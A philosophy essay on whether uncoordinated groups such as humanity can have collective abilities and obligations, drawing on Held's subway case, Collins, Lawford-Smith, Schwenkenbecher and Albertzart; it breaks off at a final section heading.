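# Collective Ability and "Ought Implies Can" for Uncoordinated Groups

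## The problem: what it means to say that "we can"

Collective ability is what people can do together, as opposed to what each of them can do alone. Hardly anyone is puzzled that two people can often carry a table that neither could lift alone. It is harder to make sense of the claim that "we" can end poverty, stop climate change or halt the development of ever more capable AI. Here "we" means millions or billions of people with no shared way of deciding anything, and it isn't obvious that such a crowd can do things at all. This matters for ethics because most philosophers hold that "ought implies can", roughly that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. On that principle, if humanity can't end poverty, it has no duty to do so.

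Much of the debate goes back to a case that the philosopher Virginia Held published in 1970 and that Lawford-Smith (2015) quotes at length in *What 'We'?*. Seven strangers sit apart in a subway car. The second smallest gets up, pushes the smallest to the floor, and beats and strangles him in full view and hearing of the other five. They do nothing, and after about five minutes the victim is dead. None of the five could have subdued the attacker alone, but two or more together could very probably have done so without serious injury to themselves. The group was also small enough that all five could have joined in without getting in each other's way.

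Any two of the five bystanders in the car would probably have been enough to stop the killing, so it sounds plainly wrong to say that nobody could have stopped it. Yet it is hard to say who could. Held's set-up rules out each single passenger, and the passengers were hardly an organisation. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, found that the strangers met none of the usual philosophical tests for a group that counts as an agent in its own right: they had no joint commitment, no unified point of view and no procedure for reaching decisions.

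Held answered that the five, as a "random collection", were responsible for failing to act as a group, and that each member therefore shared the responsibility. Schmid finds it hard to defend the step from the group's responsibility to each member's. If we blame a passenger for not subduing the attacker, we blame her for something she couldn't do. We could instead blame her for not rallying the others, which she could at least have done, but rallying people is a different act from stopping a killing. In Schmid's version of the case, one passenger calls the police, appeals to everyone in the car and finds that nobody will meet her eye. She has done all she could, yet the passengers, including her, have still failed to act together.

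The subway is also an easy case, which matters if we want to draw conclusions about humanity from it. Held considered strangers responsible only where the right action would be obvious to a reasonable person and its outcome clearly good. Doan, in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, notes that in the best-known examples in this literature, as in Held's, the bystanders have no part in causing the problem, a single joint action would solve it, and the risk is small. Climate change is not like that, and Doan doubts that we can simply scale up from one to the other. This warning seems right, but the subway is still useful for asking who was able to act, because Held has removed most of the other difficulties.

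### Agents, groups and abilities

An agent is anything that can form aims and act on them, such as a single passenger. A plurality is any set of several agents, organised or not, such as the five bystanders or all the left-handed people in Norway. A group agent is a group with its own procedure for forming goals and making decisions, such as a company or a state. Schwenkenbecher (2014) explains in *The limits of joint duties* that random collections of people are not group agents because they have no such established procedure and no identity apart from their members. A plurality that is not a group agent is an uncoordinated group. On most accounts humanity is the largest example, though philosophers disagree about how much organisation a group agent needs.

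An ability here is a power that an agent can choose to exercise, such as the power to swim. An opportunity is a situation that lets the agent exercise that power, such as having water to swim in. In Lawford-Smith's example, a student misses a protest because a flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. She still has the ability to walk and shout, but she lacks the opportunity to do so at the protest.

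Philosophers make a similar distinction between general and specific ability. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, gives the example of riding a bike. A cyclist with a broken leg keeps the general ability, since she still knows how to ride, but she lacks the specific ability to ride today. Each subway passenger presumably had the general ability to help hold someone down. It is harder to say whether any of them had the specific ability to help hold down this attacker, since that depended on whether someone else was willing to join in.

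"We can" is also ambiguous between a distributive and a collective reading. Wringe illustrates the difference in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* with two sentences about students. "The students entered the building" is normally true only if each student entered it, so its reading is distributive. "The students surrounded the building" has a collective reading, because it is true only of the students together and no single student need have surrounded anything. When two friends say "we can crochet", they mean that each of them can. When they say "we can carry this table", they may well mean that they can do it only together. "We can cut emissions" can shift between these readings, since each of us can cut our own a little, but only very many of us together can cut enough to matter. The claim that the five passengers could have stopped him is false on the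 distributive reading. It looks true on the collective reading, but philosophers disagree about whether it is, and in what sense of "can".

### "Ought implies can"

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, formulates the principle as the claim that an agent has an obligation at a given time to do only what the agent then has the ability and the opportunity to do. He takes this to follow from the concept of obligation. The principle covers objective obligations, which depend on the facts and not on the agent's beliefs, and obligations that weightier ones may override. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, gives the example of Paul, who has promised his daughter an apartment in Manhattan but can't buy her one. Vranas concludes that Paul has no obligation to buy it today, despite his promise.

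*Does ought imply can?* (Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa 2017) reports that most philosophers accept some version of the principle. One reason is that "I can't" is an adequate reply to "you ought to". If a friend rings the locked-in student to say that she ought to be at the protest, she need only reply that the door is locked. Another is Vranas's argument that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. Ordinary usage may not follow the principle so closely. Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri concluded from a series of studies that most people think obligations hold whether or not anyone can meet them, but Kurthy and colleagues dispute this.

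The student's excuse also helps determine how strong the "can" is. Her friend would be silly to reply that the laws of nature allow her to be at the protest, so bare possibility is too weak. But Wringe points out that the excuse fails if the bathroom door is so flimsy that she could easily have knocked it down.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Put the principle next to some common beliefs about humanity and a contradiction appears. Wringe sets out the argument in order to resist it. It turns on four claims:

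- Humanity ought to do certain things, such as end severe poverty.
- Ought implies can.
- Only agents can do things.
- Humanity is not an agent.

If humanity is not an agent, and only agents can do things, then humanity can't end poverty. If ought implies can, then humanity has no obligation to end poverty, which contradicts the claim at the top of the list.

Sometimes "ought" means only that it would be better if something were so. The paper *‘Ought Implies Can’* gives the example "People ought to be able to live forever", which we understand without supposing that anyone could arrange it. If "humanity ought to end poverty" means only that a world without poverty would be better, it can be true even if humanity can't end poverty. But on this reading it doesn't imply that anybody should do anything, and people who say it usually mean more than that.

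Lawford-Smith gives up the claim that humanity ought to do things. She allows that some sentences about what a group ought to do are shorthand for what each member ought to do. If a supermarket will ban plastic bags only as long as no customer complains, "the customers should not complain" just means that each of them should not. Where the sentence is not shorthand, she thinks it assigns a task to something that cannot act, and she prefers to talk about what individuals ought to do to get organised. She acknowledges that if twenty witnesses watch someone die whom they could have saved together, she can lament the suffering but not call it "avoidable", because no agent had control over the outcome. Many readers will find that hard to accept. Albertzart also rejects duties that belong to a plurality and to none of its members, arguing that an ability is something its owner can choose to use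 and that a mere plurality has no single will to choose with. According to Albertzart, Stephanie Collins also denies that large uncoordinated groups have obligations but grants that they have abilities, because she thinks that obligations require a capacity to make decisions and abilities do not.

Some philosophers give up "ought implies can". Wringe lists Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Paul Saka, Moti Mizrahi and Peter Graham among the doubters. Vranas (2024), one of its main defenders, now limits it. Suppose that each of us has promised to finish first in a race, and that each of us can. Then it is obligatory, in an impersonal sense, that we all finish first, which means at the same moment, but we may be unable to coordinate well enough to do that. For impersonal obligations, Vranas requires only that the past and the laws of logic leave the outcome open. The end of poverty easily meets this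 condition. But an impersonal obligation is not, as such, an obligation on anyone, so it doesn't determine who has to act.

Wringe himself rejects the claim that "only agents can do things". He imagines a boat that starts to sink close to land. Some of the passengers can swim and some can't, the crew are busy keeping the boat afloat, and there is no time to set up a way of deciding together. If the swimmers jump out, the crew can get everyone else ashore, though no swimmer can save the boat by jumping alone. If they all stay put and the others drown, it would be outrageous for the swimmers to say afterwards that they had no obligation because they couldn't have saved anyone. Wringe calls the sense in which they could the "can of plural agency", and holds that it needs no group agent. Schwenkenbecher and Felix Pinkert also ascribe abilities to pluralities. On this view humanity could have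 abilities without being a group agent, but that doesn't show that it can do any particular thing, and Wringe doesn't say that it does. He notes that Schwenkenbecher accepts duties for some unstructured groups but denies them to humanity as a whole, because its members can't coordinate in the way they would need to.

That leaves the claim that humanity is not an agent. Torbjörn Tännsjö would reject it, since he is willing to treat any set of people as a collective agent whose beliefs and desires are just a list of its members' beliefs and desires. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, objects that we can't tell from such a list what the group will do until we know how it decides. Sean Aas and others propose weak conditions for group agency, though not as weak as Tännsjö's, and Aas doesn't discuss whether humanity would meet them.

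### True, false or ill-formed

The dispute over the four claims affects both whether someone says yes or no to "we can" and whether they think the claim is well-formed. A claim is ill-formed, rather than true or false, when its terms don't apply to its subject, as in "Tuesday can swim".

On Wringe's view, the swimmers' "we can save the others" is true. He also gives an example of a false "we can". A demonstration was too small to make the news, and someone reproaches the people who stayed away. They answer that even if each of them had tried to come, there would still have been too few people. If they are right, "you could have got it into the news" was false of them, though it made sense.

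Lawford-Smith's argument points to the third verdict. A common test of ability asks whether someone would tend to succeed, say more often than not, if they tried. She applies it to "university students" and the ability to protest, but it is hard to say what it would be for university students, as such, to try, so the test is "nonsensical" here. Elsewhere in the paper she writes that there is nothing such groups could do, which sounds more like a verdict of false. The difference matters in practice because more people or more money might make a false "we can" true, whereas if the claim is ill-formed, the speaker first has to say which agents are supposed to do what.

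Albertzart suggests a more charitable reading of many claims about what "we can" do. Smoking can cause cancer, but nobody thinks that smoking has an ability. Similarly, a large enough crowd of hopeless darts players can hit the bull's eye, because one of them almost certainly will sooner or later. She calls this a potentiality rather than an ability. "Humanity can end poverty" might be true in this sense, as a description of how the world could go. On her account, it still couldn't support a duty, because the "can" in "ought implies can" refers to ability.

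Held could fix most of the facts about her subway car by stipulation. Nobody can do that for world poverty or for AI, so someone judging a "we can" claim has to check them, and it makes sense to do so in this order, since each question takes an answer to the one before it for granted:

1. Who is the "we", and is it a group agent, an uncoordinated group or some mixture of the two?
2. Can its members do parts that combine to produce the outcome?
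3. Do the members know which parts to play?
4. Would they succeed if they tried, and how reliably?
5. Does "ought implies can" then allow an obligation to fall on the group, or only on its members, and what does it require of each of them?

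## Deciding who "we" refers to

Before we check whether a "we can" claim is true, we need to know whether it is about a group agent, a plurality or each member separately. A receptionist at a removal firm who couldn't lift a piano herself may tell a customer, "We can move it on Tuesday." She means that the firm can, and this will still be true if the usual crew falls ill and the firm sends another. If three friends say "we can move it", they mean the three of them together, and it may stop being true if one of them hurts his back. If the same friends say "we can drive", they mean that each of them can.

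In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) points out that some properties of a group can only be read distributively. If each of us is old, we can't together be young. But we may together be strong even if each of us is weak, and the ability to move a piano is more like strength than age.

A distributive reading can make sense even for a huge group. Lawford-Smith imagines a malaria charity asking "the global community" for billions of dollars to buy mosquito nets. Every donation helps to pay for nets, so each person can take the appeal as addressed to her. The distributive reading doesn't work when the outcome depends on many people acting at once, so "We can change the government's climate policy" is not much use as a claim about each of us.

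### What makes a group an agent

The receptionist's "we" refers to a group agent only if the firm is one, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Lawford-Smith starts from conditions that Philip Pettit and David Schweikard proposed in 2006. On their view, a group is plausibly an agent if its members act jointly to do all of the following:

- set up common goals, and a procedure for identifying further goals;
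- set up a body of judgments to guide action towards those goals, and a procedure for developing the judgments;
- identify who will act on a given occasion, whether that is the whole group, some of its members or people it hires.

"Acting jointly" here requires each member to intend that the group achieve the end, intend to do her part, believe that the others intend to do theirs, and intend to do hers because of that belief. Lawford-Smith thinks this is too strong, since one person can act on behalf of a group. In her weaker version, someone (alone or with others) sets up consistent goals for the group and a procedure for assigning roles. At least two people intend the goals, the procedure and its results to bear on their own decisions, and at least one of the people involved assigns the roles. A member doesn't always have to obey; he can consider his role and decide that a personal project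 matters more.

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, argues that a rational agent is committed to working out what it would be best to do given everything it thinks, even if it often fails. This requires resolving contradictions among its beliefs, identifying its options and working out what its thoughts together imply. A group is an agent when it has this commitment as a group and deliberates from a single pooled point of view. Her example is the Manhattan Project, where Robert Oppenheimer told the scientists not to come to joint meetings with conclusions they wanted to argue for, but to share their findings and work out together what they meant. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, adopts this test and describes the commitment as one to "overall rational unity at the group level". The group must already have this commitment, even if it has not achieved that unity.

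Rovane doesn't think voting is enough, because consistent people can produce inconsistent votes. Suppose the removal firm has three partners, who should take a job if and only if the piano fits in the van and the stairs are wide enough. One partner thinks both are true, another thinks only the van is big enough, and the third thinks only the stairs are wide enough. They vote two to one that the piano fits in the van and two to one that the stairs are wide enough, but two to one against taking the job. The firm's votes are inconsistent even though each partner's votes are consistent. Pettit and Christian List think groups can avoid such results, for example by taking straw polls or by letting their votes on the premises settle the conclusion. Rovane replies that a group which keeps its decisions in line with its reasons over time is deliberating, not just adding up votes.

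### From a removal firm to humanity

The three accounts differ even on a small firm. Suppose one man founded it alone and then hired three movers. Read literally, Pettit and Schweikard's conditions exclude the firm, since the movers never acted jointly to set up its goals. It meets Lawford-Smith's conditions, because the owner assigns the jobs and the movers plan their days around them. On Rovane's test, the answer presumably depends on how the firm makes decisions. If the owner does all the thinking, it's hard to find a group point of view besides his own. If everyone pools what they know, as Oppenheimer's scientists did, the firm is a much better candidate for having one.

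A state is harder to classify. Its citizens don't jointly set up its goals in Pettit and Schweikard's sense, since most of them know nothing of one another's intentions. But it can easily meet Lawford-Smith's conditions, as ministers set goals and officials take on the resulting roles. Rovane says that her account is not a realistic model for most political decisions or for any very large group, and that the further a group is from the model, the less clear it is that the group is an agent. A state is therefore a doubtful case on her test, although Albertzart notes that several authors treat states, trade unions and global corporations as group agents. Parfit goes further than Rovane and holds that only individuals make decisions. On his view, when we say that a group has decided something, we are imputing a decision to it, using certain rules and the decisions of its members. Even if he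 is right, a state differs from a crowd because it has such rules.

The crowd in Collins's example is a "diversely-motivated and spontaneous mob" that storms the Capitol. It has no procedure, its members have no assigned roles, and they aren't committed to a common point of view, so it fails all three tests. Yet it is able to storm the building, and no single member is. As Collins says, Jacob can push forward but can't ensure that Joe pushes at the same time. This is an ability of a plurality, if pluralities have abilities at all. A real crowd may also include an organised party with a leader, and that party may be a group agent, but the crowd around it is still not one.

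Some crowds come close to being agents. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, calls groups "quasi-agential" when their members want the same thing, know this about one another, can settle on compatible plans and will accept the burdens of their own parts. Lawford-Smith imagines prisoners in a labour camp who can't communicate but are all prepared to die for their freedom. A single act of disobedience might set off an uprising. She considers saying that these prisoners are already a group agent, because their shared norms take the place of a leader. She is more confident, though, that we can explain the uprising by how each prisoner responds to the others, without attributing obligations to the group.

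Humanity is much further from agency than the prisoners. Lawford-Smith judges that it fails both Pettit and Schweikard's conditions and her own, as do "the affluent" and "the global community". According to Collins, it also fails Rovane's test, because it is one of the large groups that clearly lack a commitment to rational unity. Lawford-Smith's conditions require only two people who take the group's decisions into account, but if two friends draw up a plan for humanity and follow it, the resulting group agent consists of the two friends. The United Nations may be a group agent too, but its members are states, and it isn't humanity either.

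Humanity, or some large part of it, might still become an agent. Albertzart describes "iterated" abilities, which are abilities to create other abilities, as when a violin teacher enables a student to play. In her view, the well-off people of industrial countries can't act jointly on climate change, but some of them could take steps to turn the whole group into a group agent, which could then act. If that is what a speaker means by "we can", it would be clearer to name the people who would take those steps.

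### Joint, shared and group abilities

Albertzart uses similar distinctions to sort abilities. Several people have a shared ability when each has it separately, as with the two friends who can each crochet. If one held the yarn while the other made the stitches, they would be exercising a joint ability, which is very different from the ability each has alone. Amazon's ability to improve its working conditions isn't a joint ability either, because it belongs to a single agent, the company.

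A group agent may be able to do something that its members can't do jointly, and people can act jointly without forming a group agent. Most accounts of joint action require the participants to know about one another's intentions, and the members of a global corporation mostly don't, even if the corporation itself is an agent. Two people who go for a walk together act jointly, but it would be odd to say that they have formed a group agent. Group agents can also act jointly with one another, as in Albertzart's example of the coalition of states in the Gulf War of 1990–91. So the "we" in a claim may refer to a plurality of states, and what their individual citizens could do together is then a separate question.

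Some tasks are joint by definition, such as getting married or dancing a pas de deux. Others are joint only because of the circumstances, as when a table is too heavy for one person. The philosopher Seumas Miller restricts joint ability to these two kinds of task, which none of the people involved could do alone. Albertzart objects with the case of Adam and Bertrand, who often carry a heavy table together. Adam can carry it alone after a good night's sleep, and Bertrand can after a big breakfast. On Miller's definition, they exercise a joint ability when they are tired and hungry, but merely add up their individual abilities when they are rested and fed. It seems implausible that sleep and breakfast should determine whether they have a joint ability.

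Albertzart's other objection is moral. Clare could keep a local homeless shelter open by giving it most of her income each month, but it would be fairer for a number of people to support it together. If we accepted Miller's restriction, we couldn't say that they would be exercising a joint ability. I think Albertzart is right.

Miller can define his term as he likes, but we would then need another word for what Adam and Bertrand do together after breakfast. Clare's income affects whether the shelter needs other supporters, but it doesn't affect their ability to support it.

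### How a large group inherits a small group's ability

Collins describes two investigative journalists, Anna and Berta, who work independently. Each knows a different scandalous fact about the government, and the government would fall if both facts came out, so together they can bring it down. A third journalist, Carol, knows nothing scandalous. Collins holds that a group can do something if each member is able to do a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably bring it about. Carol's part is to stay out of the way, which she can do, so the three of them can bring down the government. By the same reasoning, humanity can too. Collins admits that it might often be pointless to say so, but insists that it is true.

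Staying out of the way can involve quite a lot. Carol mustn't warn the government or publish a forgery that discredits the real stories. Humanity must refrain from much more, because it includes the editors who could refuse to print the stories and the ministers who could have the journalists arrested. If government censors would in fact block publication, Anna and Berta can't bring down the government by themselves. But humanity still can, on Collins's definition, because it includes the censors, who are able to let the stories through. So the fact that humanity can do something doesn't show that any smaller group can.

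Collins accepts some odd results of this kind. She holds that humanity can bring it about that everyone who is able to touch their nose does so at 4 pm next Tuesday. She says this sounds ludicrous only because too few people are likely to do it, and she thinks it politically important not to plead inability when we merely lack the will. That is a fair point, but it also shows how little we may learn from such a claim. Her wording is also a problem, because humanity includes newborn babies, who can't choose to stay out of the way and so aren't able to do a part. The simplest repair is to count only people who are capable of acting.

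On Albertzart's account, the inheritance stops much sooner, because she counts an ability as joint only if exercising it would be a joint action. She allows that a group of 100 people can have the same type of joint ability as a group of 99, even if the hundredth person is useless. But most theories of joint action require something like a shared goal and some awareness of what the others intend. Carol might meet that requirement if Anna and Berta told her their plan, but billions of strangers would not.

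Even if we side with Collins, a claim about the larger group is only sometimes worth making. She notes that humanity's ability to make the Earth uninhabitable doesn't depend on particular people. If one person can no longer afford to fly but another becomes able to cut down trees, humanity still has the ability. It makes sense to say "humanity" here, because any list of names would be long and soon out of date. But nobody can replace Anna or Berta, so we lose information if we say "humanity" instead of naming them.

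We can identify the relevant people by adapting a method Parfit used for harm. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, reports that Parfit looked for the smallest set of acts such that, if nobody had performed any of them, the victim would not have been harmed. Parfit later decided that morality never needs to appeal to the effects of what we together do, but a similar method is still useful for abilities. We can look for the smallest group that could produce the outcome if everyone else behaved as they would anyway. In the original journalists case, this group includes Anna and Berta but not Carol. If the censors would interfere, the group must include them too.

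There may be several smallest groups. In Held's subway car, any two of the five bystanders would probably have been enough. There are ten possible pairs, and each bystander belongs to four of them. So none of the five is idle in the way Carol is, and "the five of them could have stopped him" is a more informative claim than "Anna, Berta and Carol can bring down the government".

### Matching the claim to the evidence

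People often give evidence about one group and then state their conclusion about another. Suppose two governments hold the world's only stocks of a nerve agent, and each can destroy its own. This is good evidence that the two governments can rid the world of it. A campaigner concludes that "everyone together can rid the world of it". On Collins's account that is true, since "everyone" includes the officials who would give the orders, and nearly everybody else only has to refrain from making more. But people who hear it may well think the campaigner has found something for them to do. They may even think the public could manage it without the governments, which the evidence doesn't support.

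The opposite mistake is to start from what everyone could do. The world would be free of the nerve agent if the two governments destroyed their stocks and nobody else made any. That doesn't mean the two governments can bring this about, because they might be unable to stop a third from producing it.

In both cases, the remedy is to make the claim about the same group as the evidence, and to say who else would have to hold back. If someone argues that humanity could halt frontier AI because two governments could, the evidence is about the two governments, so the claim should be too.

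## Checking that members can do parts that combine

Any one customer of a bank can withdraw all her savings this morning, but the customers can't all do it, because the bank keeps only a fraction of their money in cash. So once we know who "we" are, we have to check that the members can do their parts together and that the parts add up to the outcome, not just that each member can do something useful.

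Sometimes it's easy to see that members' parts combine. Schwenkenbecher describes a real accident in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. None of the passers-by could lift the car alone, but each could take some of the weight, and the car had to rise only slightly. Together they lifted it and saved his life. The accounts below agree about cases like this one but disagree about people who are too frightened to do their parts, who succeed only because there are so many of them, or who don't know that they are contributing to anything.

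### Building a group's ability from its members' abilities

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, explains a group's abilities by its members' abilities. Her example is a removal company whose four members drop a piano on a child. To find out whether the company can lift the piano off, we identify what lifting it involves and ask whether each member can do the relevant part. The company can lift it if each member can take his share of the weight, but not if all four are very weak, or if the company has only two members and the job takes four. "Groups have abilities because members have abilities," she writes, and not the other way round. Germany was able to beat England at the 2010 World Cup because Bastian Schweinsteiger and his teammates each had certain abilities, but that didn't make Schweinsteiger able to beat England.

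Lawford-Smith means this as an account of organised groups. Schwenkenbecher and Collins take the same approach to unorganised groups, and each adds a condition on how the parts must combine.

Schwenkenbecher's 2021 book *Getting Our Act Together* defines joint ability for two people, and we can extend the definition to more. Two people have a joint ability to do something if each is able to do a part, the two parts would produce the result, the parts are "compossible", and the two people are "in principle capable of intentionally combining them". Parts are compossible if they can all happen together, unlike the bank customers' withdrawals. Someone's part can also be to keep out of the way. Schwenkenbecher imagines three people and a heavy table that only two can carry at once, because of where they have to stand. The three can still move it, as long as the third doesn't interfere.

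The condition about intentionally combining the parts is meant to exclude accidents. Each person must be able to do her part as part of something larger. She needn't expect the others to do theirs, but she must be able to conceive of a pattern that includes her action and theirs. For example, people who lived during the industrial revolution could have burned less fossil fuel, which would have reduced global warming. But they didn't know that burning it would warm the planet, so they couldn't have cut back as part of an effort to prevent warming. Schwenkenbecher concludes that they were not jointly able to prevent global warming.

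Collins has no such condition. On her definition, a group can produce an outcome X if and only if each member can contribute to "a pattern of behaviours across the group that will robustly secure X". A contribution can be a habit or an omission, and the members need never have thought about X. In an example she borrows from Barbara Vetter, Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, so they can play a duet, even if they have never met. She also argues, against Schwenkenbecher, that people sometimes produce an outcome only because they aren't aiming at it. Traders might standardise the price of milk just because each is thinking about his own interests. Similarly, Collins says she is able to fall asleep, but only unintentionally.

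On Collins's definition, people in the industrial revolution presumably could have prevented global warming, but this doesn't imply that they were to blame. The definition also helps someone checking a claim step by step, because it separates whether people can do their parts from whether they know what those parts are. A leaflet might help people who merely don't know their parts, but it won't help people who can't do them.

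The definition is plausible, though, only if "a pattern" means the same pattern for everyone. Suppose Ann and Ben want to row straight across a lake with one oar on each side, but injuries have left both of them able to row only on the left. Ann can do her part in the pattern where she rows on the left and Ben rows on the right, and Ben can do his part in the pattern where they swap sides. But there is no pattern in which both can do their parts, so they can't row straight across.

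### Could the German army have overthrown Hitler?

Lawford-Smith applies her method to the claim that the German military could have overthrown Hitler, and concludes that it is probably false because the soldiers were not able to do their parts. The claim seems plausible at first because the military had weapons, strategic training and better access to Hitler than almost anyone else. But a coup needs planning, which is hard without people you can trust. Loyalty to Hitler was fierce, the soldiers had sworn oaths to him personally, and there were spies and informants everywhere. A soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant and would in all likelihood have died for it.

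Her description is a little too bleak as history, because it was possible to plan a coup, and a group of officers did. On 20 July 1944 one of them, Claus von Stauffenberg, set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters. Hitler survived, the coup collapsed within a day, and the regime executed many of the plotters, so Lawford-Smith is clearly right about the penalty.

The philosophical question is whether a risk like this makes someone unable to act. Lawford-Smith argues that a soldier can be unable to do his part even if no one forcibly prevents him. She calls requiring forcible prevention "much too strong", because the soldiers had no real option of planning a coup, even though there was something they could "very recklessly" have done.

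People do say they couldn't do something when they mean that nobody could reasonably have expected them to. A shop assistant who hands over the takings at gunpoint may say afterwards that she couldn't refuse, although she could have. If the robber had instead told her to open a safe and she didn't know the combination, she couldn't have done it however brave she was. If we call both cases inability, we need another way to distinguish them.

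It's also hard to say how large a risk would have to be to make someone unable to act. A soldier who faced a small fine or a month in prison for plotting would plainly still be able to plot. As the penalty rises to ten years and then to death, plotting becomes a worse idea, but there is no obvious point at which the soldier stops being able to do it.

Another problem with saying that the risk made the army unable to overthrow Hitler is that this treats some members' unwillingness as if it were an obstacle outside the group. Much of the danger to each soldier came from other soldiers, who might inform on him or obey an order to arrest him. If every soldier had done his part in a coup, no one would have informed on or arrested the others, and most of the danger would have disappeared. So on Collins's definition, the army could have overthrown Hitler, as long as a coup by the whole army would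 reliably have succeeded.

This changes if the group includes only the soldiers who wanted to get rid of Hitler. The loyal soldiers and the informants are then outside the group, so the danger they pose is an external obstacle, and it may well have been too great to overcome. "The army could have overthrown Hitler" may therefore be true while "the soldiers who opposed Hitler could have overthrown him" is false. Lawford-Smith's verdict is much more convincing when applied to this smaller group.

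Schwenkenbecher, who grew up in East Germany, recalls that resistance was hard to organise there because the stakes were high and surveillance was pervasive. Protests took off only once there was a critical mass of people, and in 1989 and 1990 the protesters overthrew their government. If a prohibitive risk counted as inability, we would have to say that East Germans were at first unable to protest and became able as the crowds grew, although nobody had learned to do anything new. It seems more natural to say that the growing crowds made it less dangerous for each person to do what she could already do.

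We lose little by refusing to call the risk an inability. Anyone deciding whether to count on a military coup against Hitler should have been told that it was very unlikely. And if we don't think a soldier had a duty to start one, we can say that this was too much to ask of him without saying that he was unable to do it.

### Reasons to ascribe abilities to a crowd

A sceptic could accept everything so far about the abilities of individual soldiers or passers-by and still deny that an uncoordinated group has an ability of its own. Collins gives three reasons to think it does, and regards each as some support for her view but not proof.

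She starts from the relations between the parts. The mob at the Capitol had to push together. Similarly, I can help to standardise the price of milk by buying it, but only if somebody is selling it. The outcome depends on how the parts fit together, which a list of what each person could do alone leaves out.

Another reason is that the same group ability can rest on different sets of individual abilities (multiple realisability). Humanity's ability to make the Earth uninhabitable is an example.

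Collins's remaining reason is explanatory power. We could try to explain standardised milk prices by describing the greed, thoughtlessness and abilities of each buyer and seller, but she thinks the explanation is more unified if we say that the market participants together were able to standardise the price.

This last reason looks like the weakest. If someone asks why milk costs much the same everywhere, it isn't very helpful to reply that buyers and sellers were able to make it so. An account of how sellers compete would explain more, and an economist can give one without mentioning any ability of the market participants as a group. The other two reasons are better, but they may not persuade a determined sceptic, who can say that there are only individuals, their abilities and the relations between them. Collins replies that anyone who accepts these relations, multiple realisability and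 a unified explanation already has strong reason to accept a group ability. But the two sides then agree on so much that their dispute may be mainly about terminology.

The sceptic can also say that a crowd has an "ability" only in the sense in which the volcano Krakatoa has the ability to erupt. Collins answers with the example of a passage through a forest. The plants may just have happened to grow in a way that left a gap, or thousands of people may have gradually cleared them by taking the same route over the years, without any coordination. We care which is true because only the second involves agency, and Collins thinks the word "ability" helps us mark the difference. She doesn't count everything people do together as an ability. When she and her mother are close to each other, they can't choose not to hear each other, so hearing each other isn't an ability, but making eye contact is,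 because either of them can close her eyes.

Albertzart draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. If enough people walk across a lawn, they will wear a path into it. She says the walkers have a joint potentiality to damage the lawn but no joint ability to do so, because they don't perform a joint action. The two philosophers agree about what happens to the plants, but Collins wants a concept of ability that helps explain how things come about, while Albertzart wants one that picks out what agents can choose to do. Collins allows that "ought implies can" may require an ability that people can willingly exercise. So even if the walkers have an ability to clear a path, it may not be the kind that could support a duty.

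### Robustness

Collins's definition requires the pattern to "robustly" secure the outcome. A pattern's robustness is how reliably it produces the outcome when circumstances vary a little. Without this requirement, a group would count as able to do anything it could achieve by a fluke.

Collins imagines fifty random philosophers playing darts at a conference. Each can do their part, which is to throw a dart towards the bull's eye, and it's possible that all the darts will hit. But if things went even slightly differently, at least one player would probably miss. So she holds that the fifty don't have the ability to bring it about that every one of them hits the bull's eye tonight, and that they wouldn't have it even if they all happened to hit.

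If the fifty are novices who each have a 1 per cent chance of hitting, and one player's result doesn't affect another's, the chance that all of them hit is 0.01⁵⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Even fifty experts who each hit nine times out of ten would all hit on only about one evening in 200.

Robustness also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Collins says that in early 1989 no group was able to bring about the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, because the date was too specific. But there probably was an ability to bring about its fall. She treats such abilities as a matter of degree. The East Germans of 1989 were more able to bring down the Wall than those of 1969 if their efforts would have done it more reliably. She doesn't give a minimum level of reliability, but suggests that this minimum varies with the stakes and is sometimes vague, like the boundary of baldness.

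Outcomes that are reliable only because the group is large are harder to judge. Suppose 500 novices again have a 1 per cent chance each of hitting the bull's eye, and the outcome is that at least one of them does. The chance that they all miss is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7 per cent, so the chance that at least one hits is about 99 per cent. (With fifty novices it would be only about 40 per cent.) Albertzart points out that this outcome is robust, so Collins has to say that the 500 are able to hit the bull's eye. Schwenkenbecher has to say so too, since the players could presumably combine their throws on purpose.

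Albertzart thinks this is a mistake, because a high probability is not an ability. She compares the players with Elena, who lives for ever and keeps playing the lottery. Elena is almost certain to win the jackpot eventually, but she doesn't have the ability to select the right numbers.

A defender of Collins can agree about Elena and still reject the objection, because someone may be able to win at some point without being able to select the right numbers. Somebody who buys every ticket in a lottery, for example, is able to win it without knowing which ticket will win. Similarly, none of the 500 novices can hit the bull's eye at will, but together they can see to it that somebody hits it. Or suppose that 500 volunteers search a moor for a lost child, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding her. The probability that somebody finds her is again about 99 per cent, and hardly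 anyone would object to saying that the volunteers can find her.

Albertzart could reply that the volunteers are acting jointly and the darts players are not, but this difference has nothing to do with probability. If the 500 novices agreed to throw their darts one after another until somebody hit, they would be acting jointly too, and their success would still depend on the same statistics. Albertzart is right that a high probability isn't enough for an ability, since it may be highly probable that Krakatoa will erupt, but this doesn't show that a group can't have an ability that depends on how many members try.

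In practice, the assumptions behind the 99 per cent are a greater worry. The figure depends on all 500 people throwing, which might be the least certain thing in a real case, and on their chances of hitting being independent. If there is a one in ten chance that the lights will fail and nobody will be able to hit anything, the probability of a hit falls to about 89 per cent, and it would stay below 90 per cent even with a million players. Members of large groups often share a weakness of this kind. If all the volunteers on the moor have the same faulty map, for example, they may all search the wrong valley.

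### Ability as a relation between agents

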